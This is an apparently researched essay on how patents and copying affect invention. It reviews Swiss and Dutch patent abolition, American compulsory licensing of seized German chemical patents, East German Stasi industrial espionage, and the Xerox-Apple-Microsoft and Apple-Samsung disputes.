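Food's share of exhibits roughly quadrupled in countries that kept their patents, so the Dutch would probably have shown more food in 1876 even without abolition. Food already made up 11 percent of Dutch exhibits in 1851, before abolition. If Wagenaar is right that the Dutch had neglected their patent system, abolition changed less in practice than on paper. Moser has also warned that selection was more haphazard at later world's fairs, but she doesn't say whether she means the one in 1876.

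The gap in scientific instruments is much larger and appears at both fairs. One objection is that Switzerland happened to be good at watches. Moser replies that it became a leading watchmaking country only in the second quarter of the nineteenth century, and that most of the growth came in towns where the trade was fairly new. This makes it less likely that the Swiss strength in watches was an old accident. But the Swiss had no effective patent law before that growth either, so the lack of one cannot explain the timing of the growth.

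In a later summary in *Determinants of Creativity and Innovation*, Moser (2015) added chemicals to the fields in which countries without patents specialised. Her estimates from the fairs do not support this, since those countries had a smaller share of chemical exhibits in both years.

### Patents in other people's countries

Swiss and Dutch inventors could also patent abroad. Switzerland had 2.4 million people in 1851 and France had 36 million, so a French patent could be worth far more to an exporter than a Swiss one. If many inventors relied on foreign patents, then patents still encouraged invention in Switzerland and the Netherlands, even without domestic patent laws.

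Patenting abroad was probably uncommon in 1851. Moser describes it as prohibitively expensive, and almost every country discriminated against foreigners, as the United States did with its $300 fee. Patenting abroad later became easier, and she cautiously suggests that a country's own patent law mattered less as a result. The table is consistent with this, since the gap in scientific instruments narrowed between the two fairs.

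Switzerland and the Netherlands were founding members of the Paris Convention of 1883, whose members promised to treat one another's inventors as they treated their own. A Swiss inventor could therefore patent in France on the same terms as a French one, while a French inventor could get no patent in Switzerland because the Swiss granted none to anyone. The fairs of 1851 and 1876 are thus better evidence about life without patents than the later success of Swiss chemicals or Dutch light bulbs. They also show that the two countries' policy depended on other countries not adopting it.

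### Why both gave in

Some Swiss manufacturers wanted patents. Watchmakers were among them, because rivals were copying their improvements. Some exhibitors threatened to stay away from the 1883 national exhibition in Zurich unless Switzerland adopted a patent law, but only about 50 of 5,000 withdrew. Voters accepted an amendment in 1887, and the first patent law followed in 1888.

That law covered only inventions that could be represented by a model, which gave watchmakers and machine builders the protection they wanted. A chemical process cannot be represented this way, so dye makers kept the freedom to copy that chemical firms had defended in 1883.

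This exception hurt German dye makers most. In a 1904 trade treaty, Germany reserved the right to raise its duties on Swiss dyes unless Switzerland protected chemical processes by the end of 1907. Switzerland passed a full patent law in June 1907, under trade pressure similar to what later pushed China to adopt patents. By then the Basel firms were doing their own research and had more to gain from patents than in 1883, so the German threat probably explains the timing of the law better than it explains why Switzerland changed its mind.

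Dutch industrialists were also selective about the protection they wanted. During the patentless years they pressed for a good trademark law, because adulterated butter and margarine were damaging the reputation of Dutch goods abroad. Other members of the Paris Convention reproached the Netherlands for receiving patent protection abroad without granting it at home. The domestic debate was partly moral, and Schiff describes arguments over whether imitation was unethical in itself and how it affected national pride. Parliament passed a new patent law in 1910, which took effect in 1912.

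Philips opened its research laboratory in 1914, two years after the Netherlands restored patents. It could no longer freely copy foreign lamps at home, and it could now protect its own inventions there. But General Electric's new tungsten lamps were also threatening its business, so the timing alone does not show that the patent law led to the laboratory.

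## American use of confiscated German patents after 1917

Swiss dye makers lost the freedom to copy German processes in 1907 because Germany threatened tariffs. The US government gave American firms a similar freedom about ten years later, when it seized German patents during the First World War. American firms used these patents in some branches of chemistry but not in others, so economists can compare the two groups of branches within one country.

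### The seizure

German firms dominated synthetic organic chemistry, which makes carbon compounds such as dyes and drugs. They received 70 percent of the American patents for synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910, and in 1914 Germany supplied 90 percent of the indigo Americans used. The British naval blockade cut off German dyes in 1915. The price of indigo rose from 20 cents a pound in 1914 to nearly 70 cents in 1917, while the US Navy needed more of it for uniforms.

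Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in October 1917. The act put enemy property under an Alien Property Custodian, and at first it let American firms use enemy patents only if this helped the war effort. In March 1918 Congress allowed the Custodian to sell the property as if it were his own. In November, a week before the armistice, Congress extended the act to confiscate all enemy-owned patents.

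Confiscation came too late to help much in winning the war. According to a later US Supreme Court opinion, the Custodian, A. Mitchell Palmer, wanted to protect the American chemical industry from foreign control and to stimulate production at home. His staff worked out a plan with the manufacturers, and in February 1919 they set up a company, the Chemical Foundation, to buy and license the patents.

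In *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2015) count 4,706 German-owned patents that the government took and 1,246 that American firms then licensed. The licences were non-exclusive, and any genuine American person or company could get one on equal terms by paying a royalty to the Foundation rather than to the German owner. The Foundation charged less than the market rate but still collected nearly $700,000. In 1931 three German firms were still before the US Supreme Court, seeking compensation for Du Pont's use of their inventions.

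The sale also caused a scandal in Washington. The Auckland Star's *German Patents* (1922) reported senators' claims that the Foundation had paid $250,000 for rights worth $20 million. The former Custodian who had granted them was by then running the Foundation. The government sued to undo the sale. The Third Circuit's *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1925) records its charge that dye and chemical companies had instigated the seizure to gain a monopoly. The government lost in three courts, ending with the US Supreme Court in 1926. The companies probably did get a bargain, but 326 American firms took licences, which fits badly with the charge of monopoly.

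### How much more Americans invented

American chemists had many reasons to invent more after the war, including better scientific training and high tariffs on imported chemicals. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, used difference in differences to separate the effect of the licences from these other influences. This method compares the change in a group that received something with the change in a group that did not. Here is an invented example, in American patents per year.

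| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field with licences | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| Field without licences | 4 | 6 | +2 |

The field without licences gained 2 patents a year, so the licensed field would presumably have gone from 2 to 4 without them. It reached 5. The estimated effect of the licences is therefore 1 extra patent a year, or 25 percent above the expected 4. The method works only if both fields would have changed by the same amount without the licences.

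Moser and Voena applied this to 128,953 U.S. patents granted between 1875 and 1939 in 19 classes of chemicals. These classes contain 7,248 narrow subclasses. American firms licensed at least one enemy patent in 336 of them, and the other 6,912 served as the comparison. Moser and Voena also allowed for lasting differences between subclasses, conditions in each year, and the number of patents that foreigners took out in each subclass.

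In the subclasses with licences, American inventors obtained about 0.15 more patents a year than the comparison predicted. The average subclass had 0.62 a year after 1919, so the increase was nearly 25 percent, which Moser and Voena round down to about 20 percent in their conclusions. The estimated increase is 40 percent without the adjustment for foreign patents, and 8 percent, too imprecise to rule out zero, when each patent counts only in its main subclass. Even then, each additional licence had a clear positive effect.

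American firms chose which patents to license, and they mostly chose fields where Americans were weak. Americans had produced half of the earlier patents in the subclasses with licences, compared with 85 percent in all the subclasses where enemy patents were on offer. If firms had instead picked fields that were about to grow anyway, the estimated effect of licensing would be too high. Moser and Voena think their estimate is too low, because Americans had more to learn in weak fields before they could patent something new.

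The absence of German competitors alone is unlikely to explain the rise in American patenting, because the Germans came back quickly. In the subclasses with licences, German inventors received 103 American patents in 1911, 2 in 1919 and 103 again in 1930, and patenting by American inventors rose most after the Germans had returned. Moser and Voena also ran the same test on French inventors, who lagged behind in organic chemistry too but could not use the licences, and found no change in French patenting in these subclasses.

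The French test does not rule out an effect of tariffs. Congress put a tariff on dyes in 1916 and kept chemical tariffs at around 30 percent or more through the 1920s and 1930s. Keeping out German dyes helped American firms and not French ones, and it probably helped most in the fields the Germans had dominated, which were the fields with licences. Comparing subclasses within indigo partly separates the effect of licences from that of tariffs, because all indigo makers faced much the same tariff and the same surge in demand. American patenting still rose more in the indigo subclasses with licences.

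### Why it took so long

Most firms got their licences between 1919 and 1922, but the effect on patents did not become statistically clear until 1927 and reached full size in the early 1930s. Since the patent office took about three years to grant a patent, the main burst of inventing began around 1929, six to nine years after most of the licensing. After 1932 the subclasses with licences produced over 40 percent more American patents. The 20 percent figure averages this later rise with several years of very little change.

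The delay came largely from a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that patents do not convey. German firms had also written their patents to reveal as little as possible. The chemical company BASF carefully described the apparatus, temperatures and pressures in its patents on the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen in the air, but left out the catalysts. American firms took nearly a decade to reproduce the process. During a court case in 1923, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried and failed to make cincophen, a gout drug, from the confiscated patents.

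The Winthrop Chemical Company acquired all of Bayer's American production machinery along with its patents, but could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell. The authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors, so nobody knew how to run the machines.

Du Pont tried to buy the missing knowledge from Levinstein, a British dye maker that had bought a plant Britain confiscated from the German firm Hoechst. In November 1916, Levinstein agreed to share its secrets for making synthetic indigo. Du Pont's first batches still came out green, and it succeeded only after several years of experiments. In the recession of 1920, it cut its dye research staff from 565 to 217.

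American firms also hired Germans. Kao and Tadepalli (2026) write in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* that the American chemical industry reached the technological frontier by hiring German chemists who brought trade secrets with them. They date this to the nineteenth century, which is probably a slip, since the work they cite appears to be a history of research at Du Pont from 1902 onwards. If so, some of what looks like an effect of the licences came from the chemists the licensees recruited. The licences would still have mattered, because firms could not legally have used much of that knowledge without them.

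American firms learned partly by making the products. A 2009 draft by Moser and Voena cites two American dye chemists, E.F. Hitch and I.E. Knapp, who concede that however much Americans disliked being followers, they would have to spend the first years making colours that foreigners already made. Du Pont's patents fit this account. Each additional licence that Du Pont held in a patent subclass was associated with about 0.05 more Du Pont patents a year there, and each licence held by another American firm with about 0.014 more. Moser and Voena present this only as a description, since Du Pont may have chosen licences that matched its research plans.

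Some of the gain in the later 1930s may instead have come from scientists who fled Germany. The Nazi government dismissed 1,100 scientists from German universities after April 1933, and many moved to the United States. The chemists among them would have been most useful in these fields, but the rise in patents began before they arrived, so they cannot explain its start.

### The inventors whose patents Americans used

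Baten and colleagues studied 79,591 chemical patents that Germany granted on applications filed from 1900 to 1930. They sorted the patents into 212 fields, and American firms had licensed at least one German-owned patent in 101 of those fields.

In the fields where Americans licensed German patents, German inventors' applications rose from 10.8 a year per field up to 1918 to 16.5 afterwards. In other fields, they rose from 5.1 to 5.5. After adjusting for patenting by foreigners and other factors, Baten and colleagues attribute 2.97 extra patents a year to the licensing, a rise of 28 percent. The figure varies between versions of the study. A Hoover Institution draft gave 38 percent, and *Compulsory licensing and innovation* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2017) reports a 30 percent rise for the firms whose inventions Americans licensed.

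The Germans may have been filing more patents only to protect what they had left. Baten and colleagues checked this using renewal fees. A German patent cost 50 marks a year at first, and the fee rose to 700 marks by the fifteenth year, so owners tended to drop worthless patents. The number of patents kept for at least five years rose by 17 percent, so some of the extra patents, but not all, were probably of low value.

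Baten and colleagues think competition explains the rise. A firm with no rivals gains little from a better dye, because the new dye mostly replaces sales of its old one. Once rivals threaten those sales, the firm has more reason to invent. Competition can also discourage invention by shrinking the profit from it, so economists expect new competition to encourage invention most where there was little competition before. Bayer and BASF together owned 859 of the 1,246 licensed patents, and the American licensees were new rivals to both.

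The direct evidence for this explanation is weak. Baten and colleagues found the largest increases in fields where a few firms had held most of the patents, but the individual estimates are too imprecise to be strong evidence. They also found that more German firms entered fields where licences had been granted. The licences covered only American patents and went only to Americans, so they gave the new German firms no rights. Those firms may have entered simply because the fields were promising. German patenting fell in azo dyes, the field with the most licences, which Baten and colleagues attribute to excess capacity after the war.

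Germany's largest chemical firms combined into the IG Farben cartel at the end of 1925 and divided the work among themselves, so they were competing less with one another just as their patenting was growing. Firms whose patents Americans had licensed raised their patenting in the affected fields by 91 percent relative to other German firms over the whole period, but by only 35 percent if the count stops in 1924. American competition may have taken time to affect German firms, or the cartel may have organised research better.

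A more basic difficulty is that the fields with licences were already pulling ahead before the war. Baten and colleagues estimate that these fields' lead over the others grew by about 0.2 patents a year up to 1918. The midpoints of the earlier and later periods are about fifteen years apart, so the same trend would have added about three patents by itself, which is as large as the whole effect they attribute to licensing. Their estimate went up when they controlled for earlier trends, but their control includes the trend only until 1918, so it does not test whether the trend would have continued. It might not have continued through a lost war and a collapse in demand for dyes and explosives.

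The German record is good evidence that the seizure did not cause a large drop in invention, but much weaker evidence that it caused a rise. Finding no large drop still matters, because the usual argument against compulsory licences is that they discourage inventors. German firms also kept patenting in the United States after it confiscated their patents. Their inventors received 259 American chemical patents in 1911, 32 in 1919 and 353 in 1930.

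### A single seizure, in wartime

German chemical firms were well placed to absorb the loss. Their real profits rose by 44 percent between 1913 and 1917, partly from making combat gases and other war supplies, which helped pay for later research. They kept their German patents, their plants at home and most of their skilled people. The war had already shut them out of the American market, so they lost less from the seizure than they would have in peacetime.

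German firms also had reason to think the seizure would not happen again. Baten and colleagues warn that firms may invest less in research if they expect governments to repeat such seizures, and recommend compulsory licences only if governments can credibly limit them to emergencies. A country that copies continuously gives foreign inventors no such assurance.

Patents are also an imperfect measure of invention, as the world's fairs showed. American firms that had spent years studying German patents may have become more inclined to patent, whether or not they invented more. Moser and Voena also note that chemistry journals began to cite American work more in the 1930s. This suggests that American chemistry improved as a whole, but it does not show that the licences were the cause. All of this evidence comes from one industry, chemicals, where patents protect inventions unusually well.

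Secret theft by a single competitor could have quite different effects. Kao and Tadepalli studied 164 cases of economic espionage against American firms, mostly since the mid-1990s. China benefited in 80 percent of them. Within five years of a successful theft, the victims' revenue and research spending were both about 40 percent lower than the comparison predicted. Firms that spies had targeted without success showed no such decline, which makes it less likely that thieves picked firms that would have declined anyway.

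The two results are compatible. The American licensees of 1919 got the German patents without the know-how and needed most of a decade to catch up, which gave the Germans time to develop newer technology. A spy who takes a firm's trade secrets may also get the know-how, which would shorten that delay. Kao and Tadepalli found the heaviest revenue losses in industries that spend relatively little on research, where a firm relies on an established technology and has little new to replace it. German chemical companies in the 1920s, by contrast, spent heavily on research and had new technology to replace the old.

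## East German industrial espionage, 1970 to 1989

Kao and Tadepalli measured American firms' losses from espionage. The best evidence of what the thief gains comes from East Germany, whose secret police, the Stasi, catalogued the technical information its informants sent from the West. Two economists later compared this catalogue with the record of East German industry.

### Spying around an embargo

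Soon after the Second World War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of arms and military technology to the Soviet bloc, coordinating the embargo through a committee called CoCom. They gradually extended it to industrial goods that an army could also use, much as the United States now restricts exports of AI chips, and tightened it further after Ronald Reagan became president in 1981. East Germany relied more and more on spying to keep up (Glitz and Meyersson, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, working paper, 2017).

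The Sector for Science and Technology in the Stasi's foreign intelligence service had about 260 full-time staff by the end of 1988. After the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, the service recruited more of its informants at West German universities. Most were engineers or scientists in mid-level jobs, such as Peter Köhler, who worked for Texas Instruments.

East German firms sent the Stasi lists of what they wanted. In November 1986, Wolfgang Biermann of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena applied for documents and samples of the 1-megabit memory chip. Stasi sources delivered information on how to make such circuits in May 1988 and a sample chip in June. The Stasi also opened a branch office inside Zeiss.

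Computers were the most important target, because in the 1970s East Germany's leaders decided that the country should become a world leader in computing. By 1970 its engineers had taken apart and copied more than a dozen Western machines, including the IBM 360, which the Soviet bloc used as the model for its Ryad computers.

### The surviving database

Just before German reunification, East Germany's foreign intelligence service reported that it had destroyed almost all its files, according to Baltic Worlds. One database of scientific and technical information survived by luck. It lists 189,725 items that arrived between 1968 and 1989, each with the date, the informant's registration number and keywords describing the contents. Half of the 2,968 informants sent four items or fewer, while the most productive, who worked at the East German embassy in Washington, sent 5,344.

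Glitz and Meyersson took the 2,000 most common keywords and assigned as many as they could to 16 industries. An item counted towards an industry if at least one of its keywords belonged there. One example in the published paper's online appendix is an item with the keywords "machine building", "painting robot" and "automobile manufacturing". It counted towards both machine building and motor vehicles, although "painting robot" was too rare to be on the list. They dropped the 18.6 percent of items that matched no industry, including one about a bucket-wheel excavator. Of the 151,627 that remained, 100,279 concerned computers, electronics and office equipment.

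### Measuring the gap

Glitz and Meyersson compared the two countries' total factor productivity, which is the output not explained by the amounts of labour and capital used. They estimated its growth by subtracting the part due to extra capital from the growth in output per worker. In the working paper, they assumed that a 1 percent increase in capital per worker raises output per worker by a third of 1 percent. For example, if output per worker grew by 9 percent and capital per worker by 12 percent, productivity would have grown by 9 − 12/3 = 5 percent.

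The productivity gap is the logarithm of the ratio of West German to East German productivity. The East German figures come from a reconstruction by Gerhard Heske, because official statistics were notoriously unreliable. Heske worked from internal documents that the government had not doctored for publication, and converted East German prices using goods that had prices in both currencies around the monetary union of July 1990. Conversion errors could distort the size of the gap in a given year, but they matter less for how the gap changed over time.

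For each industry, Glitz and Meyersson compared the number of items that arrived over three years, per million euros of output, with the change in the gap over the next three years. They adjusted for patent applications, the initial gap, lasting differences between industries and events that affected every industry in a given period. Industries received an average of 1.5 items per million euros. In the published results, as reported by the think tank ITIF (2022), an increase of one standard deviation, about 1.4 items, narrowed the gap by 7.3 percentage points.

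### Was it the spying?

The causation could also run the other way. Spying would look more useful than it was if the Stasi concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway. It would look less useful than it was if the Stasi concentrated on industries that were falling behind, or if West German industries that invented a lot gave informants more to steal.

Glitz and Meyersson looked for changes in the flow of information that had nothing to do with an industry's prospects. They first used only informants who were already active in 1970, because the Stasi had placed them before it knew how each industry would do. They also looked at productive informants who stopped reporting, presumably because many had retired, lost their jobs or feared discovery. The estimated effect of espionage was about 40 percent larger with the first method and more than twice as large with the second.

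These larger estimates are shaky because there were only 16 industries. In their appendix, Glitz and Meyersson apply a stricter test designed for small numbers of groups, under which chance alone would produce results as strong as either estimate about 15 percent of the time. The main estimate passes this test comfortably. It is weaker when they measure changes over one or five years instead of three, and the five-year estimate almost disappears without electronics.

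Glitz and Meyersson also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. East Germany did not share its secrets with Western countries, so its spying should not have helped France or Japan catch up with West Germany. The same comparison for 18 such countries showed no clear effect. The combined estimate was less than half the size of the East German one, but it was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as East Germany's, so the tests support the paper's conclusion only modestly.

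### How much East Germany gained

Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimate that the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War without espionage. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) reports the same result as productivity being about 15 percent higher with espionage than without it.

The estimate rose a good deal between versions. The June 2017 working paper estimated that the gap would have been 6.3 percentage points wider without espionage, which makes the ratio only about 6 percent lower. ITIF (2020) reported 10.3 percent from a later draft. The June 2017 figure was adjusted for the research that East Germany would have done itself without the spying. The published simulations start from the main estimate, which probably does not include this adjustment, but the adjustment was too small to explain most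 of the difference.

A gain of this size still left East Germany far behind. If West German productivity was 3.6 times East Germany's, the figure in the draft that ITIF summarised, the East was at about 28 percent of the Western level and would have been at about 24 percent without espionage.

The American Economic Association puts the gain from the espionage at roughly 10 billion euros a year. The Stasi's estimate for the end of the 1980s was just over 1.5 billion East German marks, or roughly 200 million euros at the unofficial exchange rate. That may be too low, because the exchange rate probably undervalues what the mark could buy at home and the Stasi may have counted only direct uses of the material. But the Stasi had reason to exaggerate its usefulness, so the much larger figure deserves some caution.

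In electronics, the industry where East Germany stole the most, espionage slowed the country's decline relative to West Germany but did not stop it. West German productivity in electronics was 376 percent above East Germany's in 1972 and 416 percent above, or just over five times as high, in 1989. Without espionage, the 1989 gap would have been 562 percent. These figures come from the working paper, because the published paper's appendix charts the industry without giving a figure.

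West Germany seems to have lost little from the spying. In their working paper, Glitz and Meyersson found no detectable effect on West German productivity or patenting, which they explain by the separation of the two countries' markets. One check in the appendix shows slightly slower growth in output per worker in the West German industries that the Stasi spied on most. Even that is far from the heavy losses that Kao and Tadepalli found at American firms, whose rivals could sell to the same customers.

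### What made stolen information useful

From 1980 the Stasi's evaluators graded incoming information from one to five and gave only 2.8 percent of the graded items the top mark, "very valuable". In the working paper, the estimated effect of one of these items is more than 70 times that of an average item. The items graded "valuable" or "average", about nine-tenths of those graded, had no detectable effect. Although items graded as low in value also seemed to help, most of what the Stasi collected was probably dispensable.

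Espionage also helped most in industries that were already close to the West German level. Glitz and Meyersson split their observations into four groups by the size of the starting gap. An item of information narrowed the gap about six times as much in the group closest to West Germany as in the third group, and they found no clear effect in the group furthest behind. They suggest that engineers in the more advanced industries were better able to use what they received, which fits the earlier evidence on tacit knowledge. The Stasi sent most of its information to electronics, which had the fourth-widest gap of the 16 industries by the published paper's measure and so was poorly placed to use it.

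Finally, espionage displaced East Germany's own research. In published estimates, an extra 1.4 items per million euros of output was associated with about 0.2 fewer patent applications per million euros over the next three years, a large fall given that the average industry filed only 0.31. Patent counts may exaggerate the loss of research, because a firm that worked from stolen designs had less that it could openly patent. By contrast, the American firms that got open licences to German patents after 1917 eventually patented more in those fields.

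The Stasi regarded the displacement of domestic research as a benefit and estimated that it had saved the economy about 75 million East German marks in research spending. That view was reasonable for any single product, but doing less research also meant that fewer engineers got practice in solving new problems, and the country needed that practice to improve on the technology it stole.

### Did the programme fail?

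The historian Kristie Macrakis, who studied the Stasi's databases for more than a decade, considers the programme a failure. In *Seduced by Secrets*, she argues that the Stasi was good at collecting secrets but East Germany was bad at using them. According to the publisher's summary, her thesis is that the Stasi "overestimated the power of secrets". She also argues that the secrecy of spying clashed with the openness that science needs.

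Macrakis welcomed the economists' study. According to Georgia Tech's *Cold War Espionage Paid Off* (2017), she told the journal *Science* that they had "basically quantified" what she had already done qualitatively. But Glitz and Meyersson concluded in the working paper that the programme "can by all means be viewed as a success".

Glitz and Meyersson reach a different conclusion from Macrakis partly because they use a different standard. They compare East Germany with how it would have done without spies, and by that standard espionage helped. Macrakis compares the results with what the country was trying to achieve. In an extract from *Science* on OODA Loop, she allows that East Germany may have caught up a little, but calls the computing effort "a fiasco". She says that easy access to secrets had discouraged investment in research, and that the memory chip then required far more spying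 and embargoed equipment than earlier projects had.

The estimates support much of Macrakis's case, including the displaced research and the widening gap in electronics, but not the stronger claim that espionage achieved nothing. She suggests studying next how individual firms used the information they had asked for. That would also show whether the gains came from the stolen designs or from other state help for favoured industries.

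### Why East Germany never stopped copying

East Germany became what *The New York Times* in May 1989 called "the Communist world's high-technology leader". But unlike the United States in the nineteenth century, it never overtook the countries it copied.

The Stasi mostly obtained documents and samples, while its informants stayed in the West, where they could go on spying. By contrast, American mills had Samuel Slater himself, and Du Pont hired German chemists. The embargo also made it hard for East German firms to buy the latest machines and learn from their makers. These firms had to work out much of the missing tacit knowledge themselves, in industries that were doing less research.

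Technology obtained through espionage also arrived late. After requesting the 1-megabit chip, Zeiss waited nineteen months for a sample, which existed only because a foreign firm had already made the chip. A country that copies finished products starts each generation behind unless its own engineers can develop the next one.

The planned economy probably mattered as well. State-owned groups of factories faced little competition, so they had less reason to improve on stolen designs. There is also no clear evidence that espionage helped them sell abroad. In the appendix's main estimate, exports grew somewhat faster for products from industries that received more information, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. One case is not enough to determine how much of the failure to lead came from copying and how much from central planning.

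East Germany already had a patent law and a patent office, but it lacked inventions that foreigners were eager to copy. American authors and Swiss watchmakers had pressed their governments for protection because rivals were copying their work, whereas East German factories belonged to the state and had few such foreign rivals. The country was still copying when the Wall fell in 1989. Reunification the next year cut its firms off from their informants and put them in competition with Western firms that had decades of research experience. Glitz and Meyersson leave open whether dependence on stolen technology contributed to the region's poor economic performance afterwards.

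## Graphical interfaces at Xerox, Apple and Microsoft

Unlike East Germany, which never got as far as enforcing rights against its own copiers, Apple went from studying Xerox's graphical user interface to suing over its own version in less than ten years. A graphical user interface lets people run a computer by pointing at pictures on a screen instead of typing commands. Xerox, the photocopier company, developed much of the technology in the 1970s. Apple built on Xerox's work, and Microsoft built on Apple's.

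### What Apple saw at Xerox

Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) developed the Smalltalk programming language in the mid-1970s. People could use it with a mouse, but it had no icons. PARC also designed the Star, a computer with icons, and Xerox released it in April 1981.

In November 1979 Steve Jobs and other Apple employees visited PARC for a demonstration of Smalltalk. In June 1981 Xerox licensed Apple to take part in a project to run a version of Smalltalk on a computer that Apple would develop, but Xerox never licensed the Star to Apple. The U.S. District Court for Northern California, in *Xerox Corp. v. Apple Computer, Inc.* (1990), took these details from Xerox's complaint and had to assume they were true at that stage. Popular accounts add that Xerox got the chance to buy Apple shares in return for the visit.

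Apple released the Lisa in 1983 and the Macintosh in 1984. It later admitted that it had borrowed heavily from the Star's icons and an IBM research report, and that the idea of making the screen resemble a desktop came from Xerox. In *Apple Computer, Inc. v Microsoft Corp* (1994), the Ninth Circuit appeals court nevertheless credited Apple with creatively combining these ideas with animation, overlapping windows and well-designed icons.

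### Apple against Microsoft

When Microsoft released Windows 1.0 with a similar interface, Apple complained, and the two companies settled in 1985. Microsoft acknowledged that its screen displays derived from Apple's. Apple gave Microsoft a free licence to use those displays in present and future programs and to license them to others. In return, Apple could use any new displays that Microsoft created for Windows over the next five years. Microsoft also promised to improve Word for the Macintosh and to delay releasing Excel for other computers. Apple's first draft limited the licence to the look of Windows 1.0, but Microsoft rejected that wording.

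Windows 1.0 arranged windows side by side, but in Windows 2.03 they could overlap, as they did on the Macintosh. In March 1988 Apple sued Microsoft and Hewlett-Packard, whose NewWave program ran with Windows, for copyright infringement. Apple claimed copyright in the look of the screen rather than in the program code, a claim that was new to the courts.

The district court asked Apple for a list of similarities and removed everything the 1985 licence covered, which was more than 90 percent of the disputed features in Windows and two-thirds of those in NewWave. The court then removed ideas, along with designs that any programmer would almost have to use. An icon for a document naturally looks like a page, for example, and a programmer who wants to show several windows at once can only tile or overlap them. This left nothing in Windows and only a few details in NewWave, such as a trash can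 for discarding files.

Because so little remained, the court would find infringement only if the interfaces as a whole were virtually identical. Apple chose not to argue that they were and appealed against the standard instead. The Ninth Circuit ruled against Apple on 19 September 1994.

Apple's loss left five basic ideas free for everyone:

- windows that show several things at once
- icons of familiar office objects
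- moving icons to give commands
- menus that appear only when needed
- opening and closing objects to find and store information

The judges reasoned that if copyright covered such ideas, the first company to think of one would corner the market. Apple could still protect its particular icons and animations. But the 1985 licence decided most of the case, so the ruling is a weaker guide to what a company may copy without a licence.

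### Xerox against Apple

Xerox sued Apple for $150 million in December 1989, while Apple's case against Microsoft and Hewlett-Packard was still in court, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xerox Sues Apple Over Graphics Software*. The trade publication Tech Monitor wrote that Apple was making essentially the same claims in that case.

Xerox asked the court to declare that it owned everything in the Star, to cancel Apple's copyright registrations for the Lisa and Macintosh, and to award damages for unfair competition, but it did not sue for infringement. Judge Vaughn Walker rejected five of its six claims on 10 April 1990. He held that the Copyright Act gave courts no power to cancel registrations, that the state-law unfair competition claims duplicated copyright law, and that Apple had not misled customers about who made its products. He wrote that if Apple had copied Xerox's work, Xerox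 should sue for infringement. Xerox may have avoided this because copyright suits have a three-year time limit and the Lisa had come out in 1983.

Walker left open Xerox's claim to own the Star so that Xerox could try to prove it had reason to fear a lawsuit from Apple. Xerox argued that Apple's suit against Microsoft had frightened off companies that might have licensed the Star. Only two companies had licensed it. If Xerox was right, Apple's suit was hurting the company Apple had borrowed from.

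The ruling did not settle whether Apple had copied the Star. Apple kept its registrations, and the ideas behind the Star remained available to its rivals. Xerox had not registered a copyright in Smalltalk, so it could not sue anyone for copying that either. Critics could fairly accuse Apple of a double standard, as critics now accuse AI companies that trained on other people's writing and restrict the use of their models' outputs.

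### From copyright to patents

Microsoft was still defending itself against Apple when its chief executive, Bill Gates, wrote a memo to senior staff on 16 May 1991. C4SIF's blog post *Bill Gates 1991 comments on patents* (2011) reproduces the passage on patents. Gates wrote that if people had understood patents and taken them out when most of the industry's ideas were invented, "the industry would be at a complete standstill today". He expected some large company to patent an obvious technique and take as much of Microsoft's profits as it wanted for 17 years, the length of a patent at the time.

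Gates proposed exchanging patents with large companies and patenting "as much as we can". Sewing machine makers had ended a standstill in their industry in a similar way, by pooling their patents in 1856. But an exchange does little for a new company with no patents to offer, as Microsoft had once been. Gates could not know what would have happened under stronger patents, but he was writing privately to colleagues, so he had little reason to exaggerate.

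Microsoft received 39 software patents in 1995, compared with 57 for Apple, 121 for Xerox and 503 for IBM. It announced its 10,000th American patent in February 2009.

Apple also relied on patents in its next big dispute over copying, when it sued Samsung in 2011, accusing it of "slavishly" copying the iPhone. Jobs had threatened to go "thermonuclear" on makers of phones running Google's Android software, according to Insurance Journal's *Apple, Samsung Finally Settle Long-Running Patent Dispute* (2018). Some of the patents covered how the phone worked. Others were design patents, which protect how a product looks. These covered a rectangular front with rounded edges and a grid of colourful icons on a black screen.

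A jury awarded Apple about $1 billion in 2012, and a retrial in 2013 reduced this to $930 million, according to the ABA Journal's *Apple and Samsung settle patent litigation case*. By the time the case reached the US Supreme Court, the award in dispute was $399 million, Samsung's entire profit from the infringing phones. The Court unanimously overturned it on 6 December 2016, according to Justia's *Samsung Electronics Co. v. Apple Inc* (2016). It held that the relevant product could be part of the phone rather than the whole phone. In May 2018 another jury set damages at $539 million, and the companies settled that June on undisclosed terms.

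Samsung lost on infringement, but the patents covered particular designs and features, so rivals could still make touchscreen phones that looked different. The Supreme Court's decision also reduced the risk of copying one part of a complicated product, because the owner of a design patent could no longer automatically claim the profit on the whole product.

### How copying can speed up invention

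In *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation* (2009), the economists James Bessen and Eric Maskin argue that copying can increase invention under two conditions, a theory that supports Gates's view of the early industry. Each product must build on the last, as Excel built on the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 and Lotus built on VisiCalc. Different firms must also try different approaches, so that having more firms makes the next step more likely.

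This example applies invented numbers to the formulas in Bessen and Maskin (2000), an earlier version also titled *Sequential Innovation, Patents, and Imitation*. Suppose a firm spends 1 on research for each new generation of a product and has a 0.5 chance of success. If no firm succeeds, progress stops. A firm working alone can expect to make 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) = 1 further invention. If two firms work separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and they can expect to make 0.75 / (1 − 0.75) = 3 further inventions between them.

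Suppose each invention is worth 10. A firm with no competitor earns all of it. Two competing firms earn 3 each, and customers keep the other 4 through lower prices. If both firms do research without patents, each can expect to earn 3 from each of three inventions. Each makes four attempts on average, at a total cost of 4, which leaves a profit of 5. A firm that only copied would earn 3, because its rival working alone would make just one invention. So both firms do research.

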